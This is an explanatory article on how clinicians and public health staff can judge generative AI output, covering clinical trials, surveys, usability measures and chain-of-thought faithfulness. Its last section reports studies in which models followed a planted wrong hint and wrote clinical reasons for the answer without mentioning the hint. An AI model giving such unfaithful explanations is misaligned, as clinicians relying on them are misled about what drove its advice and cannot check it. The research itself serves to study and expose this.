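# How clinicians and public health staff can judge the output of generative AI: limits of interpretability and usability

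## What these tools produce and what it means to rely on them well

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound in response to a request. The kind that produces text runs on large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text. Anyone with a browser can use LLMs through products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Doctors, nurses and public health staff now use them at work, and so do companies that build tools for clinics.

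People who use these tools have to decide what to do with the output based on whatever appears alongside it (some reasoning, a few sources, perhaps a statement of confidence), what the maker has published about the tool, and their own knowledge of the case. Looking inside the model won't settle the matter, since even its developers can't easily tell why it produced one drug name and not another. Interpretability is how far a person can find out why a model produced a given output. Usability is how easily that person can use the tool in the time they have. An explanation fails on interpretability if it misdescribes what the model did, and even an accurate one fails on usability if it is too long to read between patients.

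### The outputs health staff act on

The simplest output is an answer to a clinical question. A doctor types "can I give trimethoprim to a patient on methotrexate?" and gets a paragraph back. The same model can turn a description of a case into a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Other tools draft a visit note from a recording of the consultation, summarize a long chart, or draft a reply to a patient's message for the doctor to edit and send. Some summarize papers and guidelines. Public health staff may get a surveillance summary, such as a paragraph on the week's respiratory illness drawn from several hundred emergency department notes, and they act on it for a population they cannot examine.

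Some of these outputs are much easier for the reader to check than others. A doctor can compare a draft note of a visit with what she remembers, but when she asks about a drug because she has never prescribed it, she has very little to compare the answer with.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) measured which AI outputs physicians use in the United States. Of the 1,342 physicians who answered that question in January and February 2026, 39% used AI summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. Physicians also used AI to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), summarize charts (28%), draft replies to patients (19%) and assist with diagnosis (17%). The survey covers all types of AI, so some of the diagnostic tools may not use a language model. The association's headline figure of over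 80% professional use combines the 72% of physicians who reported at least one use with another 9% who weren't sure what AI their practice offered.

### How a model produces an answer

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the actual next token more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model is good at continuing text. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings from human annotators, so that it continues a question with a helpful answer rather than, for instance, another question.

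When someone asks it something, the steps are roughly these:

1. The software splits the question into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. The model passes those lists through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer a mechanism called attention mixes the numbers for one token with the numbers for others, in proportions that the model computes afresh from the text in front of it.
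3. At the end the model gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. The software picks one, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and starts again from the longer text.

Suppose the text so far is "The first-line treatment for anaphylaxis is intramuscular". To use invented numbers, the model might give "adrenaline" a probability of 70% and "epinephrine" 25%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Adrenaline and epinephrine are the same drug, so most of the uncertainty is about British or American usage. The probabilities describe how the text is likely to continue. The likely continuation is often true because much of the training text was written by people who knew their subject, but no step in the generation process compares the sentence with a record of facts.

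That is how a model produces what the field calls hallucinations, statements that are fluent, convincing and false. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that a reader can spot some of these easily, while others look correct until somebody checks them carefully. Because the fourth step involves chance, the same input can also produce a different output on a second run, as Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) point out in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*. A nurse who repeats a colleague's question to check the answer may therefore get a different one. When a model writes out step-by-step reasoning, called its chain of thought, it generates that reasoning through the same loop as the rest of its output.

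Many clinical tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The system first searches a collection of documents, such as guidelines or journal articles, for the passages that best match the question. The model then generates an answer, with citations, from the question and those passages. This gives the model relevant and possibly recent material to work from, and it gives the reader something outside the model to check. Mesinovic and colleagues see promise in this for medicine but warn that errors remain. The search can retrieve the wrong guideline or an old one, and the model can misstate a passage even when the search found the right one. The model still produces the answer, including its citations, by next-token prediction, so a citation may not support the sentence it follows.

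### Why the weights do not read as rules

Doctors have used advice based on calculations for decades, and most of those calculations are easy to follow. CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A confused 78-year-old with raised urea, normal breathing and normal blood pressure scores three. A doctor who doubts the result can trace each point to its criterion. She can also see that the score leaves out oxygen saturation, so if her patient's oxygen is low, she knows the three points don't reflect it.

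Atakishiyev and colleagues report that researchers have traditionally kept the word "interpretable" for models of this sort, such as linear regression and small decision trees, where the path from input to output is open to view. For complex models they speak of "explainability", meaning a second method that somebody applies afterwards to account for an output. (Plenty of papers use the two words interchangeably.)

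An LLM also runs on multiplication and addition, but it is harder to inspect than CURB-65, partly because many companies don't publish their weights. Even with published weights, a doctor who downloaded the model would find billions of numbers and no criteria. Typically no single weight stands for "aged 65 or over". The same weights contribute to answers about pneumonia, tax law and French verbs, and the effect of any one word depends on the words around it, because attention computes its proportions anew for each text. The word "confused" therefore has no fixed value in an LLM, whereas confusion adds one point for every patient in CURB-65.

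### Explanations, and two ways of judging them

Since the weights can't serve as an explanation, users depend on transparency measures, meaning anything shown or published to help them judge an output, such as reasoning, sources, confidence and documentation. Mesinovic and colleagues call a system transparent when its stakeholders can learn its motivation, design and implementation through documentation, user testing or other means. A tool can meet that standard without being interpretable. Its maker could publish the training data, the test results and every weight, and a pharmacist would still not know why the tool recommended a particular dose for a patient.

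The explanations users see most often are the ones the model writes itself. Such an explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing and faithful if it names the factors that drove the model's answer, and it can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a junior doctor asks whether to start a patient on apixaban or warfarin and mentions that her consultant prefers apixaban. The model recommends apixaban and gives the patient's kidney function and bleeding risk as the reasons. This explanation is plausible, and a good pharmacist might write the same. To check whether it is faithful, the doctor can delete the remark about the consultant and ask again. If the recommendation changes to warfarin whenever the remark is missing, the remark was driving the answer and the explanation left it out. Researchers call this a perturbation test, and it takes repeated runs because chance alone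 can change an answer.

I think a clinician can use an unfaithful explanation for a single decision, provided that she has the knowledge and time to check it. If a tool recommends apixaban and cites kidney function and bleeding risk, she can judge whether those are good reasons for this patient, even if they aren't what produced the recommendation. But the explanation gives her the wrong idea of what affects the tool's output, so she can't predict when it will go wrong in later cases. It can also lead her to skip the check.

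### Measuring reliance

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without the scrutiny it needs. The opposite mistake, ignoring good advice, also harms patients, so a hospital can't solve the problem by telling its staff to be suspicious. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define it more strictly as relying on a system in situations where it outperforms humans and not relying on it where it gets things wrong.

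The definition can't always be met. If a tool's errors are random and look no different from its correct answers, no reader can tell good advice from bad, and the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the tool. Judging case by case helps only if wrong answers tend to look different from right ones to someone with the right knowledge or evidence. In practice, then, a transparency measure should be judged by whether it makes wrong answers look different.

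To measure reliance, researchers record a person's own answer first, then show the AI's advice, then record the final answer. Two ratios come out of this. The first is relative AI reliance:

**RAIR** = (cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right)

The second is relative self-reliance:

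**RSR** = (cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong)

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

An invented example helps explain why we use two numbers instead of accuracy alone. Two clinicians diagnose the same 100 cases, and without the tool both get the same 60 right. The tool gets 80 right, including 50 that the clinicians got right and 30 that they got wrong. In 10 of the remaining cases, the clinicians were right and the tool was wrong. In the other 10, the clinicians and the tool were all wrong, and we assume the clinicians stayed wrong after seeing the tool's answer.

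| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| First wrong, tool right: switched | 24 of 30 (RAIR 0.80) | 18 of 30 (RAIR 0.60) |
| First right, tool wrong: kept own answer | 3 of 10 (RSR 0.30) | 9 of 10 (RSR 0.90) |
| Right after advice | 77 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

Both clinicians improve by 17 points, so the tool would look equally successful for each in a study that reported only accuracy. But clinician A gave up a correct diagnosis in seven of the ten cases where the tool was wrong, while clinician B did so in one. If the tool becomes less accurate after an update or with a new kind of patient, A will too. Some researchers apply a stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and tool together do better than either alone. Neither clinician meets it, because both finish below the 80 that the tool scores alone.

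The ratios can be calculated only if the doctor forms an answer before consulting the chatbot. They also suit a diagnosis or a choice of drug better than a discharge summary with forty statements, each of which somebody would have to score. When the tool is accurate, RSR is calculated from few cases, so a small study can get it badly wrong.

### Who uses the tools, and how far they trust them

The broadest recent survey is *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026) from Elsevier, a scientific and medical publisher that also sells decision-support products to hospitals. Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that 49% use AI for work. Among those users, 56% use general-purpose tools frequently or always, and 34% use tools made for clinical use that often, up from 22% a year earlier.

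Doctors use AI more than nurses do (57% against 41%). According to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*, the sample had 2,065 doctors and only 692 nurses, yet the overall figure of 49% is exactly midway between the two rates. Elsevier seems to have weighted the two professions equally, in which case 49% is the average of their rates, not the share of all respondents who use AI.

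Clinicians' trust in AI tools lags behind their use of them. Business Standard reported that 37% of clinicians in the survey called the tools trustworthy, ranging from 19% in the United States and 21% in the United Kingdom to 54% in Japan. Among nurses, the figure was 42%. Distrust is an attitude that doesn't always change behaviour, so low trust may not protect against bad advice. A tired doctor can distrust a draft and sign it anyway. The survey figure also doesn't show whether sceptical clinicians are rejecting correct or incorrect answers. Finding out takes an experiment that measures something like RSR.

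This is more pressing because of how people use the general-purpose tools. Business Standard lists searching the medical literature, finding drug information, professional education and preparing material for patients. Someone who asks a tool about a drug because they don't know the answer will find it hard to spot an error.

Elsevier has a commercial interest in how these findings are interpreted. In its press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), it criticizes "over-reliance on non-clinical AI tools" and recommends the kind of product it sells. It also states that 68% of clinicians report insufficient AI training, while Business Standard gives the same result as 32% who rate their institution's training as good. The two figures add up to 100%, so Elsevier probably counted middling answers as reports of insufficient training. The usage figures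 seem less open to this kind of slant, though they are also self-reported.

Clinicians in the survey also said what would raise their confidence in AI: ease of use (64%), comprehensiveness (63%), safety (62%), transparency (61%) and high-quality sources (60%). The order means little because only four points separate the first from the last. About as many clinicians want to see where an answer comes from as want the tool to be easy to use.

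## Asking the question and fitting the tool into the working day

A clinician who opens a chatbot starts with an empty text box and has to decide what to type, how much of the patient's record to copy in and when during the visit to do it. The product gives her little help with any of this. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) measured what physicians gain from using a chatbot. The randomized trial used GPT-4 in late 2023, so its results are dated, but later researchers reused its cases and scoring to test better ways of working.

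### Physicians with a chat window

Goh and colleagues recruited 50 US physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 still in specialist training. Everyone could use their normal resources, such as Google and UpToDate (a reference work for clinicians), and half also got ChatGPT Plus. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so the model couldn't have seen them in training. For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders didn't know who had used the model.

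Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. They took 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases when the researchers wrote the prompt.

Barney's *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses*, an article for the University of Virginia's health system, gives the first two figures as 76.3% and 73.7% and calls them diagnostic accuracy. They are actually scores of 14.5 and 14 on a 19-point rubric. Twelve of the 19 points are for the findings for and against each diagnosis, and only two are for the final diagnosis, so a physician could name the right disease and still score badly because she listed few findings.

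Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain why the physicians gained so little. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the physicians had to write their own, and 29 of the 50 had never used an LLM or used one less than once a month. If prompting skill matters, regular users should have gained more. Regular users with access to the LLM scored five points above those in the control group, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fits the data) ran from −7 to 16, so this is very weak evidence that they benefited.

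Perhaps the physicians got good suggestions but rejected them because they had already settled on a diagnosis. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial tested neither this explanation nor the one about prompting. Nobody recorded what the physicians thought before they consulted the model, so the trial couldn't have calculated relative AI reliance (RAIR). The rubric may also have favoured the model, which can produce complete lists of findings in seconds, while physicians had to type theirs and had an hour for six cases. The 92% comes from only three runs through the cases. The model's lead over physicians with conventional resources was 16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

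A chat window did help with another task, answering open-ended questions about how to manage patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that began at about the same time, 92 physicians answered such questions about five patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

### One question asked two ways

An invented case shows how much can depend on the wording. A 58-year-old woman comes to a clinic with two days of burning when she passes urine. She has a temperature of 38.4 °C and pain in her right flank. Her record shows reduced kidney function and weekly methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor is running late and types:

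> Best antibiotic for a simple UTI in a 58-year-old woman?

A model would probably suggest nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim, both standard drugs for an uncomplicated bladder infection. Either is a reasonable answer to the question as asked, but could harm this patient. Fever and flank pain suggest that the infection has reached the kidney, where nitrofurantoin doesn't build up to a useful level. Trimethoprim taken with methotrexate can suppress the bone marrow. If the doctor checks the reply against a guideline on simple urinary infections, it will appear correct, because the question left out the patient's symptoms and methotrexate use.

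She could have typed this instead (eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter):

> 58-year-old woman, two days of burning on urination, temperature 38.4 °C, right flank pain, no vomiting, blood pressure 128/76. eGFR 38. Methotrexate 15 mg weekly for rheumatoid arthritis. No drug allergies. I can send urine culture and bloods today. Which diagnoses fit, and which findings count against each? What else do you need to know before suggesting treatment?

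| | First wording | Second wording | What changes in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Age and sex | Fever, flank pain, blood pressure | Kidney infection becomes a likely diagnosis |
| Background | None | Kidney function, methotrexate, allergies | The model has grounds to avoid both drugs |
| Suggested answer | "Simple UTI" | None | The reply need not assume the diagnosis |
| Request | One drug | Diagnoses, findings against them, missing information | The doctor gets statements that she can compare with the patient |

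The second version takes perhaps a minute longer to type and produces a longer reply, which may still be wrong. It also requires the doctor to know that flank pain matters, and a doctor who had thought about the flank pain wouldn't have written "simple". Choosing what to tell the model takes some of the knowledge she is asking it for. She could avoid choosing by pasting in the whole note, but that puts a patient's record into a company's product. Goh and colleagues note that many US health systems now offer chatbots that comply with health privacy law, often with little or no training.

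A physician who wants an independent opinion from a model should leave her own out until the model has replied, because an instruction to disregard her opinion doesn't remove it from the text that the model is continuing. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that received the case together with the physician's answers, and told it to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Their transcripts suggested that the model used the answers anyway.

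Two colleagues who describe the same patient in different words may get different replies, a weakness that researchers measure by paraphrasing questions and planting hints. Asking twice in different words is a quick check, and conflicting replies are a reason to look further. Matching replies prove little if both questions left out an important detail, such as the patient's methotrexate.

### A redesigned way of working

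If poor prompts explain Goh's result, physicians should do better when somebody else writes the prompt. Everett and colleagues tested this between December 2024 and January 2025 with 70 physicians, using the same cases and 19-point rubric. Before each session, a facilitator showed the physicians how to paste in the entire case, so they didn't have to decide which findings to mention. The model had built-in instructions to list its own diagnoses, compare that list with the physician's, point out where the two disagreed and comment on both.

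Physicians who used the model from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted it finished with 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section, but on either figure, physicians who used it no longer scored significantly lower. In 2023, the model scored 16 points higher than physicians who used it. The gap was now between two and eight points, depending on the group and which figure is correct.

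So the gap mostly closed, but several things changed at once. The physicians pasted whole cases, had a set prompt, watched a demonstration and knew the technology better than the physicians of 2023 did. The trial can't separate these effects, and it doesn't test training, because the set prompt removed most of the skill needed to ask the question. The 75% also comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the model's opinion, so some of their improvement could be due to looking at the case a second time.

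The same result would be harder to get in a clinic. Another clinician had already picked out the relevant facts for each of these cases, whereas a real record contains years of entries unrelated to the current problem. The replies were also long. The answer form asked for three diagnoses and three next steps, but Everett and colleagues had the model offer five diagnoses and seven next steps to broaden the physicians' thinking. The average case took more than ten minutes.

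### Alerts inside the patient record

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where the typical consultation lasts about eleven minutes. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first LLM tool Penda gave these officers. An officer pressed a button in the electronic record, chose a topic and got feedback on the visit. Officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored feedback that was correct.

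In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with AI Consult, a version of the tool that runs automatically. When the officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the model the record so far and a summary of local guidelines. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up appears for serious problems, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing. The model still works only from what the officer has typed, but Penda set it to give a red alert when vital signs are missing.

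Much of the work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions produced too many red alerts about incomplete histories, and before the green tick existed, officers sat waiting in case an alert was on its way. Once many clinics were using the tool at once, it slowed down and its advice came too late. Engineers rewrote the software and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also chose GPT-4o because it was faster than models that reason at length before they answer.

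Even then many officers didn't act on the alerts. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. For comparison, it also ran the tool invisibly for officers without access. In the first month, when officers had training but no follow-up, those who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual officers and showed them how their rates compared with those of their peers. The left in red rate fell substantially. The share of visits with an initial red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, as officers began to avoid triggering alerts.

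The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records, without knowing who had used the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with access to it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers saw only what the officers wrote, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

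An officer's left-in-red rate rises just as much when she correctly overrides a bad alert as when she ignores a good one. If the rate is used as a target, she looks worse than her colleagues in both cases. This does little harm while nearly all the alerts are right, but if the model got worse, it would teach officers to follow bad alerts.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial of AI Consult at Penda without added incentives to use it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures over the next 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55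 to 1.08) is compatible with no effect. The tool did improve the notes, and experts more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool.

The same experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4%. On these figures, the officers' main problem was ignoring good advice. Only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, which is too few to judge how well officers catch bad advice.

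A tool can still matter a great deal in a single visit. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinical officer who credits AI Consult with the referral of a baby with a heart defect. She thinks she would not have caught the defect without the tool. A trial that counts treatment failures over 14 days could easily miss a case like that.

### Usability scores

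Researchers who test an interface usually ask its users to fill in questionnaires. The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, alternately positive ("I thought the system was easy to use") and negative, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each positive statement contributes its rating minus 1, and each negative statement contributes 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. A user who rates every positive statement 4 and every negative one 2 gets three points per statement, or 30 in total, for a score of 75.

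The NASA Task Load Index measures workload. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the simplest version, the score is the average of the six ratings, again from 0 to 100. Neither questionnaire measures whether the user reached the right decision. The workload index has an item on performance, but users rate that themselves.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool called AICare using questionnaires and measures of time and accuracy. AICare's predictive model estimates a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, or a pregnant woman's risk of giving birth too early. The tool shows the risk as a curve over time and lists the factors that contribute most to it, and an LLM writes a summary with advice. Thirteen participants from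 nephrology and three from obstetrics each judged five cases with AICare and five with a plain digital summary of the patient's record.

AICare's average score on the System Usability Scale was 63.9, which Zhu and colleagues call marginally acceptable. Staff at a regional hospital gave it 72, while staff in two departments at a national hospital gave it 55 and 56. Participants found it quick to learn but cumbersome, and several complained that the risk chart became messy when it showed many indicators. They reported a significantly lower workload with AICare than without it, but time per case hardly changed (118 seconds with the tool, 113 without).

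Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight participants, all from the regional hospital. Their accuracy was 72.5% with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AICare, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among the three juniors. The juniors had five cases each, so their fall amounts to two answers out of fifteen, too few to show on its own that AICare made them less accurate.

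The AICare study does show how misleading questionnaires could be. Across the whole study, junior clinicians reported a clear drop in workload and rated the tool's features as more useful than the seniors did. A hospital that collected only those ratings would conclude that juniors benefit most, without knowing whether their decisions had improved. Screen recordings of nine seniors and three juniors suggest one reason for caution, since the seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often and moved more between past trends and current results. Checking takes effort, so a low workload score can mean either that the tool has taken over a tedious task or that the user has stopped checking.

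### Reviewing drafted messages and notes

Software that drafts replies to patients does so when a message arrives, so the clinician doesn't have to ask it anything. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts had lightened their load.

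*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The institution, not the users, wrote better prompts, which raised use from 12% to 20%. The AI drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, researchers at New York University found that using a draft saves about 20 seconds per reply. A clinician who uses one draft in five loses that saving if she spends five seconds looking at each of the other four.

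Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis in which researchers used 146,000 portal conversations to compare AI drafts with what physicians write. They concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. They seem to have estimated this from how far the drafts differ from physicians' messages, not by timing the work. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often ran too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate details and left out follow-up questions. Missing context probably explains some of this. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* examined a setting where the model could see a patient's medications but not the clinic notes, and one of the main faults was again a failure to ask suitable follow-up questions.

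Researchers often judge drafts by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message the clinician sent, with a lower number suggesting a better draft. This number doesn't reflect the clinical importance of the changes. Changing "continue your warfarin" to "stop your warfarin" reverses the advice by replacing one word, while a physician who dislikes the tone may rewrite three paragraphs without altering any of the advice. Edit distance is also zero for any draft sent unchanged, whether the physician checked it carefully or never read it.

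Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with planted errors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately, and the physicians would have sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. It also reports that 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, and 75% found them safe. This was a small simulation, and physicians may take more care with patients they know. Still, a clinic that relied on a satisfaction survey and edit distance would have rated these drafts a success.

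Visit notes drafted by software raise the same problem, and they are longer. *For the record*, a review of tools that write notes from recorded consultations, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so checking is well worth doing. But while software can draft the note for a 15-minute visit in about a minute, clinicians in a simulation needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. In one comparison of products, signing in and starting the tool took four to seven steps, and with most of them users had to copy the finished note into the record by hand.

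Omissions are especially hard to catch in these notes. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the draft leaves it out, the note still reads well, and the doctor can catch the omission only by remembering the conversation. Her memory is freshest just after the visit, so if she waits until the end of the day to review her drafts, she is less likely to notice that the allergy is missing.

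## Reading the reasoning a model writes

Many tools display some reasoning with an answer, and where they don't, the clinician can ask for it. For the patient in the previous section, who has flank pain and takes methotrexate weekly, a model might write that the infection has probably reached the kidney, which rules out nitrofurantoin, that the methotrexate rules out trimethoprim, and that the doctor should therefore choose a third drug. All of this is correct, and a busy doctor could easily take it for a record of how the model arrived at its answer.

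### How an answer can bypass the written steps

A model's chain of thought can affect its answer because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. The model may need these intermediate steps for hard problems, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which argue that it does. But the question also stays in the text, so the model can draw on it directly when generating the answer and make little use of the steps in between, especially if the question resembles many in its training data.

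Barez and colleagues think the design of LLMs makes this a lasting problem. A model performs many calculations in parallel, and several may lead to the same answer, but the written chain can follow one at most. They describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. In another example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter. It never corrects the error in the text, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

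### Four criteria for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues set four criteria for a faithful chain: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

A step is causally relevant if changing it can change the answer. If someone edits the chain about the urinary infection so that the infection is only in the bladder, and the model still advises against nitrofurantoin, then the step about the kidney had no effect on the answer, even if it looked sensible.

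Causal dependence means that the model reached its conclusion through the reasoning it states. Barez and colleagues give an example where this fails. A right-angled triangle has a perimeter of 30 cm, but the prompt includes a false line saying that the sides add up to 32 cm. A model may copy 32 into its last step and present it as the result of its own addition.

A complete chain includes every factor that was critical to the answer, but not necessarily every calculation inside the model. In the apixaban example from the first section, a complete chain would have included the consultant's preference. A sound chain follows accepted standards of argument, such as valid logic. Barez and colleagues write that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly and its chain can reflect that accurately, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary. The first position makes more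 sense, because a chain that exposed a tool's bad reasoning would be very useful to a doctor.

A doctor can judge the soundness of a model's reasoning by reading it. Testing the other three criteria takes experiments, because they concern what the model would have produced from a different text.

Developers of medical AI often assume that a model's chain of thought shows what the model computed. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that referred to chains of thought in their abstracts. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, and the researchers then verified those in medicine and other high-stakes fields. In 217 of the 1,000 papers, a central method or safety claim relied on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%). That sample is small. It also excludes medical AI papers whose abstracts don't mention chains of thought,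 so the share for the whole field is probably much lower.

### Removing facts and planting hints

These experiments are perturbation tests, like deleting the remark about the consultant, so researchers can run them without access to a model's weights.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These were leading models in 2025, but newer ones have since overtaken them. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and for each step it had to quote the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer, depending on the model.

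Afolabi and colleagues read this as a sign that many of the steps were rationalizations. The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because when they removed a phrase, the same fact often remained elsewhere in the question. In the example they print, a baby has had repeated infections and has pale skin, silver hair and white blood cells with large vacuoles full of microbes. The researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned his hospital stays for bacterial infections. The silver hair and the vacuoles also point strongly to the diagnosis, Chediak-Higashi syndrome, so a good paediatrician wouldn't have changed her answer either.

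They also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and took this as further evidence of unfaithfulness. But GPT-5 initially got only eight of the 100 questions wrong, so its 31% rate is based on those eight.

Their hint experiment is more convincing. They gave each question an extra line that named a wrong letter as the correct answer, then checked whether the model chose that letter and whether its explanation mentioned the hint.

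| Model | Correct without hint | Correct with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation referred to the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | None found |

Choosing the hinted answer isn't absurd, since the hint looks like information from whoever set the question. The problem is that so many explanations gave clinical reasons for the wrong answer and didn't mention the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned it about half the time, but Claude chose the hinted answer equally often whether or not they did. The true rates of mention may be somewhat higher, because software searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint" and could miss subtler references. The models also had only two to four sentences for their reasoning.

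A doctor who types "I think this is viral" gives the model a hint. The model may then repeat her opinion and support it with textbook reasons, and she could not tell from those reasons that the answer came from her hint.

Another kind of bias had little effect on the same models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which the example questions always had the correct answer in the same position. Biases of this kind cut the accuracy of older models by up to 36%, and the pattern never appeared in their explanations. When Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test, the models wrongly picked the favoured position in only 1% or 2% of cases. A hospital therefore can't assume that a weakness in one model exists in another, or that a model that passes one test will pass another.

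### Changing the clinical picture

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions to change their clinical content. They changed the patient's age or sex, reversed a finding (so that a patient with a fever no longer had one), or replaced "mild" with "severe". Then they checked whether the model's new chain of reasoning included the edited detail and whether its answer changed. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning left out the edited detail and the answer stayed the same.

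In one example, the researchers took a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and changed "acute" to "chronic". In its written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still discussed acute mountain sickness, and it chose acetazolamide again.

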